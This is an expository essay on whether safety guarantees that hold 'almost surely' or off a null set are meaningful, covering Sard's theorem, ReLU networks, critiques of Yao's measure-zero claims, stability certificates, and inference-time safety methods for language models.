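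The example would be impossible if the function were twice continuously differentiable. As *Calculus, fractals, and analysis on metric spaces* (2010) explains, Sard's theorem would then imply that the function's values along the curve form a null set. That set is also connected, because the curve is connected. A connected null set on the line has at most one point, so the function would be constant along the curve.

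*An elementary example of Sard's Theorem sharpness* (Ferrera, 2022) gives a simpler function whose critical values fill [0,2]. It starts from the Cantor set C, which is what remains after removing the middle third of [0,1], then the middle third of each remaining interval, and so on. C has length zero, but every number u in [0,2] is a sum of two numbers in C. Both can be built from the base-three digits of u/2. Where the digit is 0, both numbers get 0; where it is 1, one gets 2 and the other 0; where it is 2, both get 2. The two numbers add up to u, and they belong to C because neither uses the digit 1.

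Ferrera then stretches the gaps in C, so that a gap of length 3⁻ⁿ becomes one of length 3⁻²ⁿᐟ³. The whole interval grows to a length of about 12.5, and the points outside the stretched gaps form a null set A. Ferrera next defines a slope function that is zero on A and tent-shaped over each stretched gap, with an area under the tent equal to the gap's original length. Integrating the slope gives a function f that has a continuous derivative and maps A onto C. The final function is F(x, y) = f(x) + f(y). Its gradient is zero exactly when x and y both belong to A, and its values at those points are the sums of two members of C, which fill [0,2].

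The critical points of F have zero area, but every value F takes is critical, which is the reverse of a constant function. Sard's theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any threshold from 0 to 2. The boundaries still have zero area, because f is strictly increasing. For each x, at most one y satisfies F(x, y) = c, so the boundary is a falling curve or a single corner.

Sard's theorem requires more derivatives when there are more inputs. For any number of inputs n, Ainouline constructs a score with n − 1 continuous derivatives whose values on a connected set of critical points fill [0,1] (*Vector valued functions not constant on connected sets of critical points*). So 783 continuous derivatives are not enough for the 784-pixel image. Ferrera cites a slight improvement by Bates, who showed that 783 are enough if the last one is also Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded.

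### Networks with kinks

A network with rectifier activations, known as a ReLU network, is generally not continuously differentiable, so the classical Sard's theorem does not apply. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) studies the decision regions of these networks, whose scores are linear (plus a constant) on each of finitely many polyhedral cells. A direct argument can replace Sard's theorem here. On each cell, face, edge or corner, the score either varies or is constant. There are finitely many of these pieces, so the score takes only finitely many values on the pieces where it is constant. At any other threshold, the boundary consists of flat sheets with zero volume.

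The exceptions do occur in practice. The score equals the final bias wherever every neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero, and a threshold at exactly that value has a boundary with positive volume. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that for almost every choice of weights, the surfaces where neurons switch on and off meet in general position. Even then, there can be flat cells, where the score is constant, and they can persist when the weights change slightly.

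Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues prove a version of Sard's theorem for a much wider class of functions with kinks in *Clarke subgradients of stratifiable functions*. They replace the gradient with the *Clarke subdifferential*, which for a function with bounded slopes is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients arbitrarily close to a point. The point is critical if this set contains zero. The function |x| has slopes −1 and 1 on either side of 0, and their weighted averages include 0, so the kink is critical. If the slope instead changes from 1 to 2, the averages range from 1 to 2, so the kink is not critical.

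Their proof divides the function's graph into smooth pieces that fit together regularly, called a *Whitney stratification*. At any point, the component of every Clarke subgradient along the piece through that point equals the function's ordinary gradient along that piece. If zero is a subgradient, that gradient is also zero, so the point is an ordinary critical point of the function on that piece. If the pieces have enough derivatives, Sard's theorem shows that the critical values from each piece form a null set. There are only countably many pieces, so the Clarke critical values also form a null set.

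For *definable* functions, Bolte and colleagues prove the stronger result that the number of Clarke critical values is finite. A definable function belongs to a family of sets and functions whose subsets of the line are all finite unions of intervals and points. One such family contains polynomials, maxima, the exponential function and all combinations of its members, so it includes networks built from weighted sums, rectifiers, sigmoids and softmax. The score of such a network has only finitely many exceptional thresholds, even on an unbounded input space. The score with a peak for each rational is not definable.

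This method needs more than smooth pieces. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) uses the Cantor set to construct a function that has bounded slopes and infinitely differentiable pieces, but whose graph has no Whitney stratification.

### Are singularities dense?

A second theorem of Whitney's, from 1955, describes the singularities of typical maps from the plane to the plane. Any smooth map of this kind has an arbitrarily small change that leaves only two kinds of singularity: folds, which lie along smooth curves, and cusps, which are isolated points on those curves. The folds and cusps together form a nowhere dense set.

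Yao (2025), by contrast, argues in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that a randomly chosen large network almost certainly has "catastrophic" points nearly everywhere. Yao reasons that large networks can approximate every smooth function and that, by Whitney's theorem, the functions with dense "catastrophic" points have "measure 1".

If a score has a continuous gradient and is not constant, its critical points cannot be dense. They form a closed set, so if they were dense, every input would be critical and the score would be constant. The score is also flat at a critical point, so it is not unusually sensitive there. A small step of length r typically changes it by an amount proportional to r², which is much less than r.

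Typical scores have isolated critical points, but "typical" needs a definition. Yao's theorem is stated only for "an appropriate topology", without specifying the measure. Nothing like Lebesgue measure exists on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. A ball in such a space contains infinitely many non-overlapping smaller balls of equal radius. If shifting a set did not change its measure, the smaller balls would all have the same measure, and it would have to be zero for the large ball to have finite measure.

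*Prevalence* is the usual substitute. A property is prevalent if there is a finite-dimensional space of probe functions such that, for any starting function f, adding almost any probe to f produces a function with the property. Sard's theorem itself shows that isolated critical points are prevalent among scores with two continuous derivatives:

1. Use the linear functions a·x as probes. The critical points of f(x) + a·x are the inputs where the gradient of f equals −a.
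2. The gradient is a map from n dimensions to n dimensions with one continuous derivative, so Sard's theorem applies. For almost every a, the vector −a is not a critical value of the gradient.
3. For such an a, the matrix of second derivatives is invertible at every critical point. By the inverse function theorem, the gradient takes the value −a at no other input nearby, so each critical point is isolated.

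A bounded, closed region then contains only finitely many critical points. For example, every input is a critical point of the constant function 0, but adding any nonzero linear function removes them all.

One can also count critical points for some probability distributions on functions. *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, 2025) studies networks with normally distributed weights as their width grows without limit. If the activation is smooth enough, the limit is a random smooth function on a sphere. The expected number of critical points is finite at every depth. As depth increases, it stays bounded, grows like a power of the depth or grows exponentially, depending on the activation.

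ReLU networks behave differently. Di Lillo simulated networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and counted local minima on finer and finer grids. The average count stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 with tanh, but with ReLU it rose from 3.1 on a grid of 768 points to 93.4 on a grid of about 3.1 million. Di Lillo conjectures that a ReLU network may have infinitely many critical points. An infinite set of critical points need not be dense, though, and a ReLU network with finitely many neurons still has finitely many linear pieces.

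Even if typical smooth functions had dense catastrophes, networks that approximate them need not have them. For example, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on [0,1], and every polynomial is differentiable everywhere, even though almost every continuous function, in the sense of prevalence, is differentiable nowhere. A family of networks that can approximate every continuous function can also approximate the function that always keeps a valve closed.

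Yao adds two empirical arguments. The first is that adversarial inputs exist for every kind of model, so real tasks must themselves be full of catastrophes. But a typical adversarial input changes the network's label and leaves the correct label unchanged, so it shows the network differs from the task. The second is that the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix differ enormously in trained networks. But this matrix measures how the output responds to changes in the weights, not the input, and a small eigenvalue means the output hardly responds.

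### What the 43 per cent counts

For ReLU networks, Yao counts the surfaces where neurons switch on or off as the sites of catastrophes. The slope can change at such a surface, but the output does not jump. Sometimes the slope doesn't change either. For example, two neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, so the output is a straight line through x = 0 even though both neurons switch there.

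The paper's worked example has 100 neurons, two inputs, a domain of radius 1 and perturbations of size 0.01. Yao calculates a catastrophe density of about 0.43 and concludes that over 40 per cent of the input space is "catastrophically unstable". The figure is an estimate of the share of inputs that lie within 0.01 of a switching line. It is plausible as such an estimate, because 100 random lines across the disc would pass within 0.01 of about 63 per cent of its points. But the formula uses only the number of neurons, the number of inputs, the domain radius, the perturbation size and some geometric constants. If all the output weights were zero, the network would return the same answer everywhere, and its catastrophe density would still be 0.43.

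The example also does not match the theorem it illustrates. With two inputs, the theorem squares the ratio of perturbation size to radius in the term for single lines but not in the term for crossings. The example does the opposite, which makes more geometric sense because a strip around a line has an area proportional to its width. If both geometric constants have the value that gives 0.43 in the example, the theorem's formula gives almost 1.

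In another formula, for large networks, the density approaches 1 as the perturbation shrinks, although fewer and fewer inputs lie within a shrinking distance of finitely many lines. Yao uses this formula to derive a maximum safe complexity of about 0.000028 neurons or parameters. A policy with one parameter that always returns the same number would exceed that limit by a factor of over 35,000.

Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, and attributes this to real data lying on surfaces of much lower dimension than the input space. But switching surfaces have only one dimension fewer than the input space, so they generally cut through the data surfaces too. If being near a switching surface were catastrophic, ordinary data would constantly trigger catastrophes.

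Yao submitted this paper on 3 July 2025. A text dated 13 September has the same abstract and still contains these arguments.

### Do safe parameters have measure zero?

The earlier preprint, *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, June 2025), concerns sets of policies instead of sets of inputs. Yao claims that the set of weights that make a ReLU network robustly safe has Lebesgue measure zero.

The proof defines a safety margin M(w), the smallest distance from any input to the decision boundary of the network with weights w. A network is safe if M(w) ≥ ε. M is continuous, as stated in the proof, so if M(w) is strictly above ε, it stays above ε for all weights in some small ball around w, and that ball has positive volume. This contradicts the proof's next claim, that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can bring M(w) from above ε to below it.

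One counterexample is a small network that takes an input x in [0,1], computes the score a·max(0, wx + v) + b, and opens a valve when the score is positive. Let w and v lie between 0 and 1, a between −1/2 and 1/2, and b between −3 and −2. For every input in [0,1], max(0, wx + v) is at most 2, so the score is below −1 and the valve stays closed. The decision boundary, if there is one, lies beyond x = 3, more than 2 away from every input. These settings fill a region of volume 1 in the four-dimensional space of weights, and every network in that region is robustly safe for every ε up to 2.

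The last step of the proof has a separate error. It assumes that a set has measure zero if every small ball around each of its members contains a point outside the set. The irrational numbers meet this condition but do not have measure zero.

If safety required a network's output to equal an exact number at some input, the safe weights would typically form a null set, as the solutions of an equation usually do. But a requirement such as "keep the harm below c" is an inequality, so it can still hold after small changes to the weights.

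Yao's own experiment also suggests that the set of safe policies has positive measure. Of 50,000 randomly sampled linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 0.01. If the safe set had measure zero, random draws from a density would almost surely never land in it. The experiment uses a looser definition of safety than the theorem, but a developer could find a policy that meets this looser definition by sampling.

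Yao tries to extend the result to policies with a small permitted error, arguing that if the policies with no error form a null set, so do those with error at most ε, for every ε > 0. In the proof, Yao claims that the policies with error at most ε are a subset of those with error at most some smaller δ. The inclusion runs the other way, because a looser limit admits more policies. Yao elsewhere defines the error as the measure of the unsafe inputs, which is at most 1 for a probability distribution. Taking ε = 1 would therefore make the set of all policies null.

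In that definition, Yao also treats perfect safety, meaning no harm on any input, as equivalent to zero error. The two guarantees differ, because the valve policy that fails on the rationals has zero error under Lebesgue measure but is not perfectly safe.

Yao also claims that training almost never reaches a safe policy, because a typical smooth path misses any set whose dimension is more than one below that of the space. This argument assumes that the safe set is that thin, which would not follow even if the set had measure zero. A surface in three-dimensional space has measure zero, yet paths easily cross it. The argument also assumes that training follows a typical path, but gradient descent moves toward lower loss. For example, if the loss is the squared distance from a single point, gradient descent with small steps gets arbitrarily close to that point from any start.

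Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, directly compute connected regions of parameter space in which every setting of the weights provably meets a given specification. When later training would take the weights outside the region, they project the update back into it. On benchmarks for continual learning and fine-tuning, their method matched or exceeded heuristic methods at preventing a model from forgetting earlier tasks.

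Some of Yao's claims hold. For any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails on another input. Checking that a policy is safe on every input is also hard in the worst case. Yao shows this by turning a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. A fast general safety checker could therefore tell whether a formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast method for that. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a stronger hardness result for agents in a bounded setting.

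*The Specification Trap* (2025) cites both the measure-zero claim and the hardness result as proved. It disputes only the source of the difficulty, which it says is the use of a fixed specification. The two claims need to be treated separately because the hardness proof does not depend on safe policies being rare. Even with the hardness result, many individual policies are easy to check, including the one that never opens the valve.

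## Proofs of almost-sure safety for learned policies

A fair coin tossed forever lands heads at some point with probability one, because the chance of n tails in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. But someone who controls how the coin lands can keep it on tails. Many proofs about policies that act over time also give probability-one guarantees that depend on randomness, like the earlier guarantee for a walking robot under random pushes.

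### Winning surely and almost surely

In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) describe a game in which, each round, one player throws a snowball at the left or right window while the other simultaneously chooses which window to stand behind. If the thrower follows a deterministic rule, some sequence of choices by the opponent avoids every snowball. If the thrower tosses a coin to choose the window, each throw hits with probability 1/2, so the opponent eventually gets hit with probability 1, whatever strategy they use.

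A player wins *surely* if some strategy always reaches the goal against every opponent, and *almost surely* if some strategy reaches it with probability one against every opponent. The thrower wins almost surely but not surely. The proof assumes that the opponent cannot predict the coin. Software usually computes its "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number called a seed, so an opponent who learns both can dodge every throw.

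Winning *limit-surely* is weaker than winning almost surely. It means that, for every ε > 0, the player has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability above 1 − ε. In another of their games, a player hides behind a hill and wants to run home, while an opponent holds a single snowball. The snowball can hit only if the opponent throws it in the round when the player runs. If the player runs with probability p in each round, the chance of this is at most p. With p = 0.01, the player gets home with probability at least 99 per cent. A smaller p raises this bound, but no strategy gets the player home with probability one against every opponent.

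The three notions also differ in how long the player may have to wait to win. De Alfaro and colleagues show that a player who can win surely can do so within a fixed number of rounds. If the player can win only almost surely, the expected number of rounds is bounded but the actual number is not. If the player can win only limit-surely, neither is bounded. Almost-sure and limit-sure winning are equivalent in a finite *Markov decision process*, where a single player acts against chance instead of an opponent.

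### How feedback reaches null sets

A run can reach a null set even without an adversary. Suppose the state is a number x and the policy adds −x to it at each step. The state is then exactly 0 after one step, wherever it starts. If the system fails only at 0, perhaps because another part of the software divides by x, the failure set is a single point. Every run fails, but a tester who draws states at random will almost surely miss that point.

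A condition on the closed-loop map T, which takes each state to the next state under the policy, excludes this. If a set N is null, then T⁻¹(N), the set of states that T sends into N, must also be null. The set of starts that reach N after any fixed number of steps is then null, and so is the set of starts that ever reach N, because it is a countable union of these null sets. In the example, T⁻¹({0}) is the whole line, so the condition fails. A policy that adds −x/2 instead has T(x) = x/2, which meets the condition, and only the start 0 ever reaches 0.

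A continuously differentiable T meets the condition if its derivative is invertible at almost every state. Near any such state, T has a smooth inverse, and smooth maps between spaces of equal dimension send null sets to null sets. A mechanical stop violates the condition, because a robot arm that pushes against it ends at the same angle from a range of starting states. If every step adds noise with a probability density, however, almost every run avoids a given null set after the start.

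In continuous time the condition is not enough, because a run passes through uncountably many moments. A drone descending from 200 metres to the ground passes through exactly 100 metres. The states at that altitude have zero volume, but a policy that fails there fails on every such descent. If the drone reads its altitude only ten times a second, it will usually skip the exact 100-metre value.

### Convergence from almost every start

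Control engineers often want a system to settle at a target state. Aleksandr Lyapunov's classical method uses an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory. Under standard conditions, such a function proves that the system converges from every starting state. *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem* (Rantzer, 2001) gives a test that proves convergence from almost every starting state.

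Let the state move according to x′ = f(x), where f is continuously differentiable and f(0) = 0, so that a system at 0 stays there. Suppose there is a continuously differentiable function ρ ≥ 0, defined away from 0, such that:

- ρ(x)f(x)/|x| has a finite integral over the region |x| ≥ 1;
- the divergence of ρf is positive at almost every x.

Then almost every start converges to 0.

We can think of ρ as the density of a fluid that moves along the trajectories. The density at each place stays constant over time, and positive divergence means that new fluid appears almost everywhere. For some r > 0, let Z be the set of starts whose trajectories are more than r from 0 at arbitrarily late times. The flow carries Z onto itself, so no fluid enters or leaves Z. If Z had positive volume, the new fluid appearing in it would increase the total, which is impossible if Z contains a finite amount of fluid,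 because the density is constant. Z must therefore have zero volume. This argument works when 0 is stable, meaning that trajectories that start close enough to 0 stay close to it. Without stability, Z might contain an infinite amount of fluid, so Rantzer uses a theorem about recurrence instead.

One of his examples is the system

x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂²,  x₂′ = −2x₂ + 2x₁x₂.

With ρ = |x|⁻⁴, the divergence is 4|x|⁻⁴, which is positive, so almost every starting point converges. The exceptions are the points with x₂ = 0 and x₁ ≥ 2. This half-line is nowhere dense, so most starting points are some distance from it.

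But starts near the half-line can travel very far before they converge. Writing z = x₁ + ix₂ turns the system into z′ = z² − 2z, and w = 1/z then satisfies the linear equation w′ = 2w − 1. Solving it shows that a run from (3, δ), for small δ > 0, reaches a distance of about 3/δ from the origin after 0.55 time units and then returns. With δ = 0.001, that distance is about 3,000 units. If the system must stay within 1,000 units, a strip of starts with positive area violates this limit, even though almost all of them converge. *Almost Global Stochastic Stability*, which extends Rantzer's theorem to systems with noise, warns that even a start close to the origin might first move far away. In an example from *Injectivity and Almost Global Stability of Hurwitz Vector Fields* (2015), almost every start converges to the origin although the origin is not locally asymptotically stable.

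Engineers may still prefer the weaker guarantee because it makes controllers easier to design. If u is the control, Rantzer's divergence condition is convex in the pair (ρ, uρ), so averaging two solutions gives another. Lyapunov functions lack this property when the engineer must find the controller at the same time. Rantzer discusses a system with two good controllers whose Lyapunov functions cannot be joined by a continuous path of valid ones. Researchers are still studying how Rantzer's inequality relates to other stability conditions. *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity* (2026) derives the inequality from one such condition but leaves the opposite direction as a challenge.

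For some systems, a continuous controller can at best reach the target from almost every starting state, not from all of them. Suppose a policy sets the angular velocity of an arm that can turn full circle, as a continuous function of its angle, and the target is 0°. The arm must turn clockwise just to one side of the target and anticlockwise just to the other, so its velocity must also be zero at some other angle, and an arm that starts there never moves. A satellite that can take any orientation in space has a similar limit. If a continuous controller brought every orientation stably to the target, its motion would continuously shrink the whole space of orientations to a point within that space, which is topologically impossible. A discontinuous controller can avoid the problem, for example by always turning the arm clockwise from the angle where it would otherwise stand still.

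The closer the arm starts to the standstill angle, the longer it takes to move away. If the distance from that angle grows exponentially at rate λ, an arm that starts at distance δ takes about ln(1/δ)/λ to get one radian away. With δ = 10⁻⁹ and λ = 3 per second, this is 6.9 seconds. An adversary who places the arm a thousand times closer adds only another 2.3 seconds. But no deadline holds for almost every start. A ten-second deadline fails for all starts within about 10⁻¹³ radians of the standstill angle, and this set has positive measure.

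### Supermartingale certificates for learned controllers

When a system has random noise, even a good controller will sometimes move away from the target, so an energy-like function cannot decrease at every step. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, require it to decrease on average. Their certificate is a *ranking supermartingale*, a continuous function V ≥ 0 such that, at every state x outside the target region,

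E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε

for some fixed ε > 0. The policy can be a neural network, and they train a second network to serve as V.

If such a V exists, the run reaches the target region with probability one from every start. V cannot fall below zero, so its average can decrease by ε only a limited number of times. The expected time to reach the target region from the start x₀ is therefore at most V(x₀)/ε steps, and the probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(εt). For example, if V(x₀) = 5 and ε = 0.1, the expected time is at most 50 steps, and the probability of needing 1,000 steps or more is at most 5 per cent. Lechner and colleagues assume that the run cannot leave the target region once it enters.

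Unlike Rantzer's, the guarantee covers every starting state, but it can fail for noise sequences that together have probability zero. For example, suppose a walk moves one step towards its target with probability 0.6 and one step away with probability 0.4. The distance to the target decreases by 0.2 per step on average, so this distance can serve as V. Someone who controls the noise can still make every step go away from the target. The certificate also assumes a known noise distribution. If an adversary can raise the probability of a step away to 0.6, the distance grows on average and the certificate is no longer valid.

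To prove the inequality at every state, Lechner and colleagues check a stricter version at finitely many grid points. They assume that the state space is closed and bounded, and that the policy and the system's dynamics have limited rates of change. The stricter version adds a margin large enough to cover any change in the two sides of the inequality between grid points. They bound the average over the noise with interval arithmetic, since sampling would give only a statistical estimate. When a check fails, they use the failing state to train V further.

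This worked for a two-dimensional system and for an inverted pendulum, each with a policy network that had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. At the 0.002 spacing used for the two-dimensional system, a region of the same shape needs at least 50,000 points in two dimensions and over 240 trillion in six.

A policy can be safe even if the search for a certificate fails. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) identifies a property that holds almost surely but that no earlier real-valued supermartingale certificate could prove, and develops new certificates for such cases.

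### A false theorem about almost-sure safety

A system that eventually settles at a target may still leave a safe region on the way. To keep it inside, *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) uses a function h that is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary. The controller must keep the average rate of change of h at or above −h. Without noise, this condition keeps the system safe because h shrinks at most exponentially and never reaches zero. The paper states that the same condition also keeps a noisy system safe forever with probability one.

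*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this theorem with a simple counterexample, Brownian motion on a line. Let the safe region be x ≥ 0 and let h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is above −h whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. The theorem therefore implies that the system almost surely stays in the safe region, but Brownian motion from any positive start goes below zero at some time with probability one.

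The original proof works through a sequence of time intervals and assumes that together they cover all future time. For Brownian motion, all the intervals after the first crossing of a chosen level shrink to a single instant, so the proof does not cover what happens afterwards. According to So and colleagues, five other works had relied on the guarantee.

They also prove a corrected version, in which the push away from the boundary must grow without limit as the state approaches it. If the noise has constant strength σ, a push of γσ²/h keeps the state off the boundary with probability one when γ is at least 1/2. A push proportional to 1/√h also grows without limit, but too slowly, so the state reaches the boundary with positive probability. A motor with a maximum force therefore cannot guarantee almost-sure safety if the noise stays this strong at the boundary.

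### Almost surely safe text

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, seek an almost-sure safety guarantee for language models. Their method, InferenceGuard, guides the model's choice of *tokens*, the words and word pieces that make up a response, without changing the model's weights. A separate cost model rates the harm as the response grows, and the response counts as safe if its total cost stays within a budget d.

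InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z₀ = d, and after each token it becomes

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cost of the token)/γ.

The discount factor γ, 0.999 in the experiments, makes later costs count slightly less. Dividing the remaining budget by γ expresses it in terms of the current step. The policy can then account for past costs without storing them separately. The objective adds an infinite penalty whenever z is zero or less.

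The main theorem states that if an optimal policy for this objective exists and has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely. This is because if responses over the budget had positive probability, the infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. So the assumption of finite cost already implies that an almost surely safe policy exists. The theorem does not show that a particular prompt has a safe response, or that a search will find one.

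Ji and colleagues describe almost-sure safety as safety "with a probability approaching one". In the study of games, winning with a probability approaching one is called limit-sure winning, and almost-sure winning requires a probability of exactly one. The difference matters little for an optimal policy here, because the finite vocabulary and maximum length allow only finitely many responses, and the policy alone decides which one it writes. If at least one response is within the budget, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy choose only safe responses.

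Their other theorem, on the existence of optimal policies, assumes the model's hidden state contains everything needed to compute the costs. It also assumes the cost is *lower semi-continuous*, meaning it cannot suddenly be higher at a state than at states arbitrarily close to it. The penalty violates this at z = 0, because any positive remainder, however small, avoids it. Applying the penalty only when z is negative would fix this, and with finitely many responses an optimum exists anyway. The theory also treats safety costs as nonnegative, but the average costs in the experiments are often negative. With negative costs, a response could go over the budget and come back under it, so a rule that forbids ever going over is stricter than the original requirement.

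The practical difficulty is that an ordinary language model gives every possible response a positive probability. It computes a score oᵢ for each token i and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(oⱼ).

Softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so in exact arithmetic every token has a probability above zero. If each token of a harmful 20-token response has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, the whole response has a probability of at least 10⁻¹²⁰. Random sampling would almost certainly never produce it, but the model is still not almost surely safe. To make the model almost surely safe, a developer has to block tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, while always leaving at least one safe continuation.

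InferenceGuard samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the unmodified model, at temperature 1 and without the usual cut-offs for unlikely tokens. It penalises continuations that exceed the budget and keeps the best quarter. If all of them are unsafe, it samples again, avoiding the tokens it has just tried at each position. After the second round, it accepts whatever is left, even if it is unsafe. A critic, a smaller network that predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget, can help choose among continuations.

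| Model | Method | Safe responses | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | unmodified | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | unmodified | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

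These are large improvements, and the responses from Beaver, which had already had safety training, also scored higher for helpfulness on the reward model. But about one Alpaca response in eleven still exceeded the budget. Repeated sampling helps little on prompts where nearly every response is unsafe. If each sample for a prompt has a 99 per cent chance of exceeding the budget, there is a 7.6 per cent chance that 256 independent samples will all exceed it.

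The 100 per cent result on Beaver does not establish almost-sure safety either. If the 3,400 test prompts are a random sample, observing no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.09 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so harmful responses that it rates as harmless would not count as failures. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to future work.

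The system could instead return a fixed refusal after the last failed round. If the cost model rates that refusal as within the budget for every prompt, and the system checks every other response before returning it, then all its responses are within the budget surely, not only almost surely. Users would get more refusals, and the guarantee would still depend on the cost model.

### Methods from 2026

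Several later methods also control a model's output without retraining it, though most aim for something other than almost-sure safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits only the expected cost. Its ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a positive factor that depends on the response's reward and cost, so every response the original model could give remains possible. If rewards lie between −R and R and costs between −C and C, no response becomes less likely by a factor of more than exp(2(R + λC)/β), where λ is the weight on cost and β controls how far the policy may move from the original. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

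*Anchored Decoding* (2026) aims to reduce the risk of copying protected text. Like InferenceGuard, it keeps a running budget, but its budget limits departures from a model considered safe. This guarantees that no response is more than eᴷ times as likely as it is under the safe model, where K is the total budget. With K = 5, a response that has probability 10⁻¹² under the safe model can have probability at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee rules out a response entirely only if the safe model cannot produce it.

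*C-SafeGen* (2026) splits a response into separate claims and has a guardrail model check each one. At the strictest setting, every claim must pass, while looser settings save time by going back to revise less often. Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the model that does the checking. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds such a checker's average error over a distribution of prompts, with high probability over the sample used to compute the bound. Because the bound covers only the average, an adversary who chooses the prompt can still look for cases the checker gets wrong.

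*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) offers no safety theorem but reports experiments on prompts written to be harmful. The method adjusts the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens until a moderation system gives the response a low harm score. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly all flagged responses, typically within two adjustments. The adjusted lists always remained closest to the original tokens, even though no text would produce those exact numbers. The defender therefore benefits from the gaps between the countably many lists that texts can produce.

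### Learners that almost surely find the truth

Learning itself also has almost-sure guarantees. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible truths, and updates it as data arrive. In 1949, Joseph Doob proved that, under mild technical conditions, the learner's beliefs converge to the truth with probability one if the data are independent draws from the true distribution and different truths give different distributions. This holds for every truth outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

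The learner's prior therefore determines which exceptions count as negligible. Suppose a learner is certain that a coin is fair, but it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The learner never finds this out, and Doob's theorem still holds, because the prior gives the true bias probability zero. A prior with full support solves the problem for a coin or a die, but it may not when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

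David Freedman showed in 1965 that when observations can be any positive whole number, the pairs of true distribution and prior for which the learner's beliefs converge to the truth form a meagre set, so failure is topologically typical. For a typical pair, the learner's expected confidence in any given open set of distributions, including sets that exclude the truth, comes arbitrarily close to one again and again. This does not contradict Doob's theorem, because for each prior, the true distributions that cause failure have prior probability zero.

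The philosopher Gordon Belot used a similar contrast in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) to argue that Bayesian learners are overconfident. Suppose a learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and wonders whether it contains only finitely many 1s. The prior gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and divides the rest among all sequences with finitely many 1s, with a positive share for each. The learner is certain that it will eventually converge to the right answer. But someone who picks each digit after seeing the learner's current belief can keep it from ever settling on an answer. They can add 0s until the learner is 90 per cent sure that the 1s have stopped, then add digits that look like coin tosses until this confidence falls below 10 per cent, and repeat.

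Sequences on which the learner's confidence keeps swinging between high and low have prior probability zero, but they are topologically typical. Any finite beginning has a continuation that raises the confidence above 90 per cent and another that lowers it below 10 per cent. For each k, the sequences with at least k such swings therefore form a dense open set, and the sequences with infinitely many swings are the intersection of these sets. Belot objects that Bayesian learners must be certain they will avoid failures that are typical in this sense.

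Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that we should read convergence theorems as statements about large but finite amounts of data. After any finite number of observations, the learner can hold only the more modest belief that it is probably close to the truth. In 2016, Adam Elga pointed out that certainty of convergence depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of countably many non-overlapping events add up to the probability of their union. Bayesians who require only finite additivity can doubt that they will converge.

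In 2018, Jessi Cisewski and colleagues criticized the use of topology to decide which sequences are typical. In a topologically typical sequence of 0s and 1s, the share of 1s so far keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. A learner who treated typical sequences as probable would have to be almost certain of these swings before seeing any data, which would be immodest. This is a strong reply when the data come from a process like coin tossing. It doesn't help when someone chooses the digits in response to the learner's beliefs, because that person can produce one of the exceptional sequences on purpose.

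## What proofs say about finding rare failures

Someone who chooses a learner's data digit by digit can produce a sequence that random data would almost surely never contain. Similarly, someone who chooses a policy's inputs can sometimes find a failure that random inputs would almost surely miss. Fifty queries are enough to narrow down the location of some failures of probability zero, but no computer could finish a search for others.

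### What clean random tests establish

If a policy fails on a random input with a small probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This drops below 5 per cent once np exceeds 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For a million tests, that limit is about three in a million. Lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion such tests.

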